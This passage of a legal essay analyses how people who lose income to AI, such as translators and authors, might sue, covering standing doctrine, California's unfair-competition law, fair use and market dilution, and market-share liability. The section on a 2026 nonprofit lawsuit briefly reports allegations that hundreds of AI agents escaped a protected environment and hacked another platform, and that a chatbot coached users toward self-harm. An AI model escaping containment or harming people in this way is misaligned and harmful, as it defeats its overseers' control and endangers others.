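Congress could pass a statute that lets a person sue over a harm nearly everyone shares, but since 2021 showing a violation of the statute has not been enough on its own to sue in federal court. The rule comes from a dispute that began in 2011, when a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a TransUnion credit report flagged his name as a possible match with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone whose file carried such an alert, and a jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeals court later reduced.

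In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), Justice Kavanaugh asked whether the harm closely resembled one for which American courts have traditionally allowed lawsuits. TransUnion had sent third parties reports with alerts for only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, a lawyers' organisation. Those 1,853 had standing because their harm resembled defamation. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's files, and Kavanaugh compared it to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer. They had faced a risk that a lender would see the alert, but they were not entitled to damages for a risk that never came about. Justice Thomas, dissenting with three colleagues, argued that American courts had historically required only the violation of a private right.

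Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing* (2021) predicted that the ruling would hamper group lawsuits over "bare violations" of statutes. A translator who has lost fees to AI would still pass Kavanaugh's test, because lost money is the plainest kind of concrete harm. A student who fears that AI will close the profession before she can enter it is more like the 6,332. If Congress required employers to warn staff before replacing them with AI, an employee who received no warning but kept her job might have no claim for damages in federal court, regardless of the sum set by the statute.

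### Losses that arrive through a market

A translator loses income to AI when a developer releases a product and her clients then choose to use it. Two opinions that Kavanaugh wrote a year apart give some idea of how courts treat a loss that depends on the choices of third parties.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged Food and Drug Administration decisions that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, but they predicted that some women who took it would have complications and come to them for treatment, taking up their time and raising their insurance costs. The Supreme Court unanimously found this chain of events too speculative. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the Court, also worried that such claims would have no clear limit, since firefighters could then challenge looser building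 codes, and teachers could challenge an immigration policy that filled their classrooms. He accepted, however, that regulating one business may predictably injure its suppliers, customers or competitors.

Fuel producers relied on that last point in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). The EPA had approved California rules that made carmakers produce more electric vehicles and fewer petrol ones, so the producers' loss depended on what carmakers built and drivers bought. California had estimated that the rules would reduce demand for petrol by more than $1 billion in 2020 and more than $10 billion in 2030. Once the producers sued, the state argued that electric cars had become so popular that striking down the rules would change nothing. An appeals court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two.

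Kavanaugh asked why California was still defending the rules if they made no difference. He wrote that the whole point of the rules was to reduce fuel sales, and that the producers needed to show only "a predictable chain of events", without statements from economists or carmakers. Even a small increase in revenue would count as a remedy, in his view. Dewey (2025), in *Quick Take*, describes a sharp dissent by Justice Jackson, who thought the decision would feed a perception that moneyed interests have easier access to the Supreme Court than ordinary citizens.

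Translators could use the producers' argument. Many clients buy AI translation to pay translators less, and a developer may advertise that saving, much as California's own forecasts predicted the fall in fuel sales. Both of Kavanaugh's cases were challenges to a government agency, but a claimant who sues a private company must meet the same three requirements. Skadden's *Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing* (2025) notes that the limits remain unsettled for businesses further removed from a regulation, and suggests that such businesses can strengthen their position with evidence of its effect on them. A language teacher who has lost students because fewer people need to learn Spanish would depend heavily on such evidence.

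The requirement of a cure is harder to meet if translators want an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. If a court stopped the developer with 40 percent of the market from selling translation, most of its clients could move to the other three developers, and few might return to human translators. A claim for damages avoids this problem because money makes up for past losses whatever the clients do next. But it raises the question of whose AI caused which loss. Someone who knew only the totals in the example would attribute two-thirds of the lost dollars to AI and, if losses follow market share, about 27 percent to the largest developer. A translator could sue on plausible allegations about her own clients, but would later need evidence from them.

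### The suit in San Francisco

The Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that Article III does not bind state courts. Thomas remarked in *TransUnion* that the majority had left class actions like Ramirez's to state courts. Each state sets its own rules on who may sue. North Carolina's supreme court, for example, held in 2021 that when the legislature gives a person a right to sue, that person need not show any further injury. California's constitution does not limit its courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", but some California statutes restrict who may sue under them.

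On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits used one of those statutes to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities in San Francisco. The nonprofits were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* rests on a California law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely mainly on the words "unlawful" and "unfair". The word "unlawful" lets a claimant rely on violations of other laws, and the nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

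The nonprofits attack five practices, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
- work towards artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them
- the release of advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
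- the release of systems that break into other people's computers
- the release of systems that their developers may be unable to contain

The nonprofits want two court orders. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The other would stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

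Before 2004, any of these groups could have brought such a case on behalf of the public without having lost anything. Some lawyers abused that freedom by threatening small businesses with lawsuits over trivial violations and collecting settlements. Voters removed it with a ballot measure, Proposition 64. A private claimant must now have suffered an injury in fact and have "lost money or property" because of the practice. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A.", California's supreme court said this test was substantially narrower than the federal one, which also covers non-economic injuries. A defence brief in an earlier case about OpenAI, which appears in HackerNoon's *The OpenAI Case*, used that passage to argue that people who complained of being denied permission and recognition had not suffered an economic injury.

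The nonprofits say they lost money because they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's supreme court accepted a loss of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to the health insurer's practice of threatening doctors who referred patients outside Aetna's network. The association's staff spent at least 200 hours looking into the policy and advising members, and the court held that staff time diverted in this way could count as lost money or property. For the time to count, the practice must have threatened a genuine mission that the organisation was already pursuing. Money spent on preparing or conducting the lawsuit does not count.

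A federal court would probably have rejected the same argument. The medical associations in the mifepristone case had also diverted money to studies of the drug and public campaigns against the agency's decisions. Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against a defendant. So the nonprofits had good reason to sue in state court under state law.

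The companies can still argue that a group that exists to campaign about AI diverted very little by doing so, whereas the medical association could point to particular hours that its staff would have spent on something else. The nonprofits also have to connect their spending to the practices they challenge, and they are suing five groups of companies at once. Bot Mutiny found that, as of 13 November, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

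The complaint begins with an incident in July 2026 in which, the nonprofits say, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. It also covers an attempt to hack a university library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, biological weapons and human extinction. None of the five practices at issue is the replacement of workers. The nonprofits have an obvious legal reason to concentrate on hacking, which is already illegal, whereas taking a translator's clients by offering a cheaper service is not. Even a complete victory would do little for translators, because the first order would leave every model already on sale on the market, including those that replaced them.

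### Translators and their associations

Translators could try suing under the same California law in their own names. In *Law Offices of Mathew Higbee v. Expungement Assistance Services* (2013), a lawyer who helped people clear their criminal records accused a rival business of doing the same work without a licence to practise law. He had never dealt with the rival, but said he had lost business, cut his prices and spent more on advertising to compete. A California appeals court held that this was enough for standing. A translator with similar losses could therefore meet Proposition 64's standing requirement. She would still need to identify an unlawful or unfair practice, whereas the lawyer could at least point to the rules on who may practise law.

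She also would not get her income back. Private claimants under this law can obtain injunctions and restitution but not damages, and restitution only returns what the defendant took from them. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a company had expected a commission of more than $30 million if its client won a military contract in South Korea, and it alleged that a competitor had won the contract with bribes and sexual favours. California's supreme court refused to make the competitor hand over its profits under the Unfair Competition Law, because the money had never belonged to the claimant. It did let the company pursue a separate tort claim for interference with its business prospects, which requires an independently wrongful act. Translators' future fees are also money that they hoped to earn but never had, and translators have no bribery to allege in support of a tort claim.

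An association might sue for its members instead. In federal court it can do so if at least one member would have standing, the case fits the association's purpose and the members need not take part individually. This works better for an injunction than for damages, which usually depend on what each member lost. The association must also identify an injured member. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged rules that exempted some logging and other forest projects from public comment. Justice Scalia and four other justices required an identified person and refused to rely on the probability that one existed. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the Sierra Club, with more than 700,000 members, was practically certain to have some who would visit an affected forest.

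A translators' association could meet these requirements with one member who has kept her clients' letters. No association could do the same for the jobs that the bank in the first section never advertised, because it could not name a member who would have got one. Even the translators' association would have difficulty under California's Unfair Competition Law, since the state's supreme court held in 2009 that an association cannot use its members' losses to satisfy Proposition 64. It would have to rely on its own losses, perhaps the cost of retraining members or answering their calls for help. Under *Aetna*, this spending would count only if it was separate from the lawsuit.

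### The state as claimant

California's Attorney General and certain other public lawyers can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. Public officials have already sued AI companies over other harms. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and eight more states sued in October, alleging that the chatbot had coached users to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal reports that the eight states want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. As reported, neither set of claims concerns lost work.

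A state can also sue as *parens patriae*, or parent of the country, to protect the general welfare of its residents. This is the closest American procedure comes to having a claimant for a loss that everyone shares. The leading case is *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982). Federal law required apple growers in Virginia to offer work to Americans before bringing in foreign workers. Puerto Rico alleged that in 1978 growers favored Jamaican workers and turned away Puerto Ricans or dismissed them on false grounds. The growers replied that the workers could sue for themselves, and that Puerto Rico had no stake of its own in a private dispute.

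The trial judge agreed with the growers, partly because the case involved only 787 temporary jobs and Puerto Rico had nearly three million people, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Justice White explained that a state needs an interest apart from those of particular individuals, such as the health and well-being, "both physical and economic", of its residents in general. The injury must affect a substantial part of the population, but a court should count indirect effects as well as direct ones. He suggested asking whether the state would be likely to address the problem through its own laws if it could. Puerto Rico could sue because it had an interest in protecting its residents from discrimination and in their equal access to the federal employment scheme.

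Large-scale displacement would fit this description well. A state with only 3 percent of the translators in the example would have 3,000 of them, and states already legislate on unemployment and retraining. But White decided only that Puerto Rico could sue. Puerto Rico accused the growers of violating federal statutes, and a state that sued AI developers over lost translation work would also have to find a law they had broken.

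A state suing over losses from AI would also have to decide what remedy to seek. Puerto Rico sought a declaration and an injunction. Ten years earlier, Hawaii had sought damages from Standard Oil of California and other companies, which it accused of fixing the price of petroleum products. Hawaii claimed for its own purchases and also for damage to its economy as a whole. Few claims have come closer to describing a diffuse economic loss than this second one, which said the companies had restricted opportunities in manufacturing, shipping and commerce and had held the economy "in a state of arrested development".

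In *Hawaii v. Standard Oil* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to let Hawaii recover damages for harm to its general economy. The antitrust statute compensates injuries to "business or property", which Justice Marshall took to mean commercial interests, so Hawaii could claim for what it had overpaid as a customer. He reasoned that much of the damage to the wider economy only reflected losses to consumers and businesses, who could sue for themselves, so paying the state too would compensate the same losses twice. A court would also have to work out how the price-fixing had affected every other influence on the state's economic health.

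Marshall's first concern, that defendants would pay twice for the same loss, has less force for displacement if translators have no claim of their own. His concern about measurement has more force. In a price-fixing case, a court can at least compare the price charged with a competitive price, but nobody knows how a state's economy would have developed without AI. *Hawaii* interpreted one statute and does not prevent a legislature from allowing damages for harm to a state's economy in another. It also did not restrict injunctions. In 1945, the Court had let Georgia seek one against railways that the state accused of conspiring to fix freight rates in a way that held back its economy.

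Lost taxes would give a state an injury of its own, so it would not need to sue on behalf of its residents. Wyoming sued successfully in 1992 after Oklahoma required its power stations to burn some Oklahoma coal, which reduced the tax Wyoming collected on coal from its own mines. But that loss involved a specific tax on a specific product. In 1976, a federal appeals court rejected Pennsylvania's much looser claim that inadequate federal disaster relief after a hurricane had reduced its tax revenue. The court warned that almost any government policy has some effect on what states collect. If translators would have paid 5 percent state income tax on the $1 billion they lost, the states together lose $50 million a year. A judge would have to offset that loss with the extra tax from the clients who saved money and the developers who earned it, much of which may go to other states.

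## Harm to a market rather than to a work: copyright and AI training

Authors have an advantage over most people who lose income to AI, because developers copied their books to train it. Copying a protected work without permission generally violates its owner's rights so, unlike the translators, an author does not have to persuade a judge to recognise a new duty. Developers often admit the copying and rely on fair use, a doctrine that makes some copying lawful. That defence depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the copied work.

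Judges have had to decide whether AI-written books that copy nothing can harm the market for the books a developer used in training. Market dilution is the theory that they can, because AI may produce so many competing works that readers stop finding or buying the originals. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco accepted the theory but ruled against the authors who had sued. That opinion is probably the closest an American court has come to treating diffuse displacement as a harm the law should recognise.

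### Fair use and the fourth factor

American copyright gives authors exclusive rights for a limited time to encourage people to create new works. It protects an author's expression but not ideas, styles or genres, so anyone may write another romance about a duke. The Copyright Act lists four factors for deciding whether copying was fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. Judges weigh the factors together, and the copier has to prove that the use was fair.

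Under the first factor, judges mainly consider whether the use was "transformative", meaning it added something new and had a different purpose. The fourth factor is usually the most important. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of the song "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court told judges to consider both the harm the defendant had done and the harm that would follow if such copying became widespread. A judge can therefore add up the effects of many copiers, even if each does little damage alone. The Court also limited the kind of harm that counts. A savage parody may put people off the original song, but that loss is irrelevant because nobody buys the parody as a replacement.

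### Substitution on a large scale

Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, ruled on a claim by thirteen authors, most of them famous fiction writers. Meta had used their books to train Llama, its family of language models. It had first discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but found that publishers generally did not hold the necessary rights. It then downloaded at least 666 copies of the authors' books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer free copies regardless of copyright. Meta expected generative AI to earn it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

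Meta won easily on the first factor. People read the authors' books for entertainment or education, whereas they use Llama to edit emails, translate passages or write computer code. Chhabria held that, because Meta's use was so transformative, the authors could win only if the market effect weighed decisively in their favour.

He considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book. The model might reproduce the text and let people read it without paying, but neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. The authors relied mainly on the second, the licence fees that Meta had not paid. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because everyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee, so the owner would always win on this factor if that fee counted. He found the third, dilution, far more promising,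 although the authors had hardly mentioned it.

Chhabria began with a reader who buys a romance novel written by a language model instead of one written by a person. The AI novel has replaced the human one even if the two share no sentences. Meta and a group of law professors argued that a model's outputs matter only if they infringe copyright. Chhabria replied that copyright exists to preserve the incentive to write, and that a lost sale weakens that incentive whether or not the competing book resembles the one it displaced.

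Chhabria thought judges had not needed this argument before because they were usually comparing one original with one later work. A single novel takes few sales from any other in its genre, and the law can tolerate that much competition. But a language model can generate millions of works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity that the originals required. He concluded that nothing earlier courts had considered came close to this potential to flood a market.

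Meta also relied on cases in which video game companies had copied a console maker's code to make compatible products, and courts had accepted the resulting competition as legitimate. Chhabria distinguished those cases because the game companies had needed only the functional parts of the code, while Llama writes better because it processed the authors' choice and order of words. Meta's copying also distinguishes it from the second schoolmaster in Gloucester, who took the first school's pupils without copying anything that belonged to it.

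The damage would vary from work to work. Chhabria doubted that AI would greatly reduce sales of books by Agatha Christie, whose readers look for her by name, but he thought it could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed or from selling enough to keep writing. He expected news articles, gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels to be more vulnerable than memoirs.

### The baseline

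To measure dilution, a court has to imagine the market without the copying. According to Chhabria, that means a market in which language models exist but developers have not trained them on copyrighted books. A model trained only on books that are out of copyright might still write competing books, and copyright gives no protection against that competition.

Suppose a gardening guide would sell 10,000 copies without competition from language models, 8,000 if it competed with a model trained only on free texts, and 5,000 if that model had also been trained on copyrighted books. The author loses 5,000 sales to the last model, but only 3,000 of them count as harm from using the books. If developers learn to get the same quality from free texts, none of the lost sales will count. Chhabria saw plenty of evidence that books make models more creative and better at writing at length, but nobody had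 estimated how many sales authors lost because of that improvement.

Chhabria did not resolve how many books to take out of the imagined training data. In explaining the theory he removed copyrighted books in general, but when he listed what the authors had failed to show, he asked about a world in which developers could not copy *their* books. Removing every copyrighted book would probably make a model noticeably worse at writing novels, while removing the work of thirteen authors would probably make no detectable difference. If only the plaintiffs' books are removed, almost no author could ever show harm. *Campbell*'s instruction to consider widespread copying supports removing copyrighted books in general, and without it the theory fails for the same reason that a single polluter can deny causing smog.

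### Why the authors lost

The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for judgment. In reply to Meta's motion, they referred briefly to an expert report that discussed articles about AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Chhabria found that this left four questions open:

- Could Llama itself write such books, or would it soon be able to?
- What were the AI-generated books on Amazon, and did they compete with these authors' memoirs, stories and novels?
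- How far did they reduce the sales of the books they competed with, and would the effect grow?
- How much worse was the threat because developers could copy the authors' books?

The authors answered that a court could infer the harm without figures. They cited *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), in which a federal appeals court in New York had done so. But the Internet Archive let people download complete copies of books, so the court had to infer only that some readers would take a free copy instead of paying for one. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria would have had to infer five things: that people could write competing books with Llama, that they would do so, that readers would buy these instead of books by human authors, that these authors' books in particular would lose sales as a result, and that copyrighted training material had made Llama meaningfully better at writing the competing books.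 Even if each inference were 80 percent likely to be right given the ones before it, there would be only a 33 percent chance that all five were right.

Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible short-term effect on sales of the authors' books or of other books in the training data. This is weak evidence about dilution. Other companies' models were already available, so any fall in sales might have begun earlier, and sales shortly after one release cannot show what effect better models will have. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but once it had produced evidence that sales had not suffered, the authors needed contrary evidence, and they offered no figures. Chhabria admitted that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality".

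The authors were also poorly placed to argue dilution, because many have readers who look for them by name. Lesser-known writers have the most to lose but are less able to pay for experts, and the next Agatha Christie may not yet have written anything for a developer to copy. Like the analysts the bank in the first section never hired, she would find it hard to show a court what she had lost.

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested part of the missing chain in a 2025 study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They asked trained writers and AI models to imitate well-known authors in short passages. Expert readers preferred the human versions when the models worked only from written instructions, but preferred the AI versions after the researchers had further trained a model on an author's complete works. The result bears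 directly on Chhabria's fourth question, since access to the books changed what the model could do. It does not establish lost sales, because readers judged short passages rather than choosing books to buy. Training a model to imitate one author also differs from including her novels among millions of other texts. Chhabria suggested in a footnote that a developer would have a weaker defence if it designed a model to produce competing works.

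The ruling bound only the thirteen authors, because Chhabria had decided their individual claims before considering whether they could represent anyone else. He predicted that authors with better evidence would often win. He thought a developer that lost would not necessarily have to stop, because it could pay for licences, and he dismissed as ridiculous the suggestion that such losses would halt the technology.

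### Schoolchildren and machines

Two days earlier, William Alsup, another judge of the same court, had rejected the idea of dilution in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about the books Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. According to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), he held that training on copyrighted works was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The claims about the library later led to a class settlement. The plaintiffs had warned that training would lead to an explosion of competing works. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well could do the same, and that copyright law is not concerned with such "competitive or creative displacement".

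Alsup was applying the general rule on competition to books. A pupil who learns from her teacher's novels and then writes better ones may take his readers without violating his rights. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison, because a school does not produce a machine with which one person can write countless books. But scale alone does not fully answer Alsup's point, since it is not obvious why a million competing romance novels would wrong anyone if one does not.

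A better defence of Chhabria's position is that the court is judging the developer's copying, and the million novels are evidence of its effects. A pupil normally reads a book that somebody has bought or borrowed, whereas a developer makes copies, which the law prohibits unless an exception applies. Dilution therefore has an unusual role, because lawful competition from the novels could make the earlier copying unlawful even though nobody could sue the people who wrote or sold them.

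The US Copyright Office had taken a position closer to Chhabria's a few weeks before either ruling. It concluded in its May 2025 report that some training may be fair use and some may not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes. The Office also thought that the fourth factor could cover a flood of works of the same kind as those in the training data, though it acknowledged that no court had applied the factor this way. Its reports are only advisory for judges.

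### A direct competitor

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit issued a ruling that Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, used material derived from those headnotes to develop an AI search tool for lawyers.

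Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The court did not need to add up small losses, because Thomson Reuters knew which company had copied its work and which product threatened its sales.

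The decision still gives some help to authors who argue dilution. Ross's tool did not show users any of the headnotes, and the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, counted this in Ross's favour when he considered how much Ross had taken. According to the law firm FKKS, he still found against Ross on the market effect because its product threatened Westlaw's business and its opportunities to license data. So a court can find market harm even if a product never shows its users the copied text. But the harm in Ross's case came from one product made to do the same job as Westlaw, whereas a general-purpose model does many jobs and competes with a particular novel only if somebody uses it to write another.

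Reactions to the ruling divided predictably. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit stressed it was not deciding a case about generative AI.

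### The case against OpenAI and Microsoft

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan may decide the question next. *In re OpenAI* combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those that the Authors Guild and the New York Times brought in 2023. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, of which 29 supported the authors and publishers, 19 supported the companies and eight supported neither side (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). At least 44 addressed dilution. Stein had not ruled when Kang wrote on 20 November.

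The US government supports the companies. The blog ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026) reports in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* that the government called dilution "deeply flawed" in a statement of 1 September. The statement relied partly on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court assessed fair use separately for each use of a work. The government argued that training a model and writing a novel with it are separate uses, so the novel cannot count against the training. It also argued that works which merely share a genre with the training data do not cause the kind of harm that copyright covers.

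The argument from *Warhol* would prevent the law from recognising the spread-out loss at all, because a judge would see no lost sales in the training alone and would find each novel lawful when considered separately. Chhabria avoided that result by treating the novels as an effect of the training, which is a natural reading of a factor about "the effect of the use" on a market. The government also made the practical objection that only the largest technology companies could afford licences. The administration may not have prepared this position much internally, since Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key agencies.

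Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that favours wide access to books and research, sided with the companies. In its brief, which Kang describes, it called dilution "ordinary competition" and argued that the fourth factor covers substitutes for what an author has expressed, not new works that compete for the same readers. It also warned that judges could not confine such a rule to AI. If flooding a genre counts as harm, the copyright owner of an early detective novel might use the same rule against human imitators who had studied it closely. Chhabria's reasoning contains a partial answer, because he thought that no person or earlier technology could produce enough works for dilution to matter, but judges would still have to decide how many works are enough.

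The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, gave the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* romances. Copyright gives her no right to block AI-assisted romances that copy nothing from hers, even if readers choose them. The publishers and entertainment unions on the other side focused more on the size of the loss. The unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who had predicted that better models would make writers of genre fiction more worried about AI replacing them on Amazon. Hendrix reports that the economist Joseph Stiglitz, whose work on losses through prices is discussed earlier, joined a brief for the authors and publishers.

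The Copyright Alliance argued that developers already pay to license training material, so unpaid copying harms an existing market. It cited the Associated Press's deal with OpenAI and the New York Times's deal with Amazon. It also told Stein that *Kadrey* and *Bartz* were poor guides to his case. Chhabria had rejected the argument about lost licence fees as circular, but Stein must follow the federal appeals court in New York, which has been more receptive to it. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about scientists who photocopied journal articles, that court counted lost fees because publishers had created a workable way to collect them.

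If the Copyright Alliance is right, judges may never need to decide whether market dilution counts as harm. A licence fee is an ordinary debt that one company owes one owner for one act of copying, and its size depends on what the text is worth to the developer. A novelist might get a few hundred dollars for the use of her book and lose many times that in sales to AI-generated novels. The fee would leave most of that loss uncompensated.

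### Individual rights and a collective loss

Sag (2026), a copyright scholar at Emory University, raised the objection most relevant to diffuse displacement in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supported neither side. He described dilution as a set of speculative collective harms and called individual rights "a poor fit" for them. He accepted that indirect substitution, which can occur without copied text in the output, might count in appropriate circumstances. Chhabria had borrowed the distinction between direct and indirect substitution from an earlier article in which Sag used it to argue against counting dilution.

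Three hypothetical writers show how poorly copyright fits this kind of harm. A romance novelist whose books a developer copied loses half her sales to AI-generated romances. A second romance novelist loses just as much, but the developer didn't copy her books. A well-known memoirist finds her books in the training data but loses nothing. Copyright gives the first and third a claim, though the third would have trouble proving market dilution. The second has suffered the harm the dilution theory describes but has no right to sue over it. The first would also have trouble showing that her loss came from the copying of her books in particular, since the model would have written much the same romances without them.

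Zheng Dai and David Gifford's *Outputs of Generative Diffusion Models Are Often Unattributable* (2026), which Sag cites, suggests that image generators have this last problem. If nobody can trace an output to particular works in the training data, the harm is to the copied works as a whole rather than to any one of them.

Sag's objection is weaker against the fourth factor than it would be against an ordinary claim for damages, because that factor already requires a judge to consider more than one copier. The objection also matters less once the claimants have defeated the fair use defence, because under the Copyright Act the owner of a work registered in time can choose statutory damages, ordinarily between $750 and $30,000 per work, without proving any lost sales. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers in *In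 re OpenAI* assert rights in 10.8 million works. If each work qualified for a separate award, the ordinary minimum would total $8.1 billion.

Under copyright law, unlike the law of negligence, a court could therefore consider the loss to a whole market in deciding whether the copying was lawful, and then award damages to individual owners without working out what each had lost. But compensation would then depend on the number of works copied rather than the size of the loss. If the awards were equal, the memoirist in the example would get as much per book as the romance novelist, and the writer whose books nobody copied would still get nothing.

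### What copyright would leave the translators

A translator can own copyright in a translation, so some of the 100,000 translators might have a claim against the four developers. Suppose that the developers copied published translations by 20,000 of them. If the profession's annual loss of $1 billion to AI fell evenly, the other 80,000 would bear $800 million of it, and copyright would give them no claim however large their losses became. They also could not base a claim on the copying of their colleagues' work, just as the ship's hirers in *Robins* could not base one on the damage to its propeller.

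Even the 20,000 may not own what the developers copied. Under American law, a commissioned translation can belong to the client from the start if both sides agree to this in writing. A translator of washing-machine manuals may have signed such an agreement with every client. The manufacturers would then hold the right to sue, including any that have since replaced her with AI.

Translators who did keep their rights would have to show harm to the market for the copied translations, but most of their lost income would have come from new commissions. A literary translator may receive royalties on a novel, and an AI version of the same novel could reduce them. A manual's translation is rarely sold more than once, so its translator loses income mainly because demand for her future work falls. Chhabria's concern for the incentive to create might persuade a judge to consider future work, but the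 fourth factor still refers to the copied work.

The baseline would reduce the claim further. Parliaments and international organisations publish large collections of text in several languages, and developers can train translation models on these without copying anyone's novels or manuals. Suppose that models trained only on such material and on licensed translations would have caused $900 million of the $1 billion loss. At most $100 million would count as the effect of unlicensed copying. The 20,000 translators would bear $20 million of that, or $1,000 each. If the developers had never used an unlicensed translation, the profession would still have lost $900 million a year, and no translator would have had a copyright claim.

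## Market-share liability: dividing responsibility when the maker is unknown

A translator whose clients have switched to AI often cannot tell which developer's system they use. Ordinary tort law would require her to identify the company that caused her loss. In the 1980s, several American courts relaxed that requirement for women whose mothers had taken the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) during pregnancy. The best-known decision divided the damages among the drug's makers according to how much each had sold, a rule called market-share liability.

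### A drug with two hundred makers

British researchers invented DES, a synthetic substitute for oestrogen, in 1937, and nobody patented it. From 1947 the Food and Drug Administration allowed American companies to sell it for preventing miscarriage, and estimates of how many pregnant women took it range from 1.5 to 3 million. The agency banned that use in 1971, after studies linked the drug to a vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters. The cancer took at least ten years to appear, and by then few daughters could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and pharmacists had often filled prescriptions with whatever they had in stock.

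Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, sued eleven companies, saying that DES had given her a malignant bladder tumour. A trial judge dismissed her case because she could not say which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California reinstated it by four votes to three in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980).

Justice Mosk, for the majority, started from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could clear himself. Both hunters were in court, but only five drug companies remained in Sindell's appeal, and the maker of her mother's pills might not be among them. Sindell also argued that the companies had acted together, because they relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing. Mosk answered that this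 is common practice in industry, and that treating it as a joint wrong would make almost any manufacturer liable for the defective products of its whole industry.

The court divided liability by sales instead. Sindell alleged that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had sold 90 percent of the DES on the market. If she sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken, each would owe a fraction of her damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the Supreme Court of California decided that a single company with 10 percent of sales did not meet the "substantial share" requirement.

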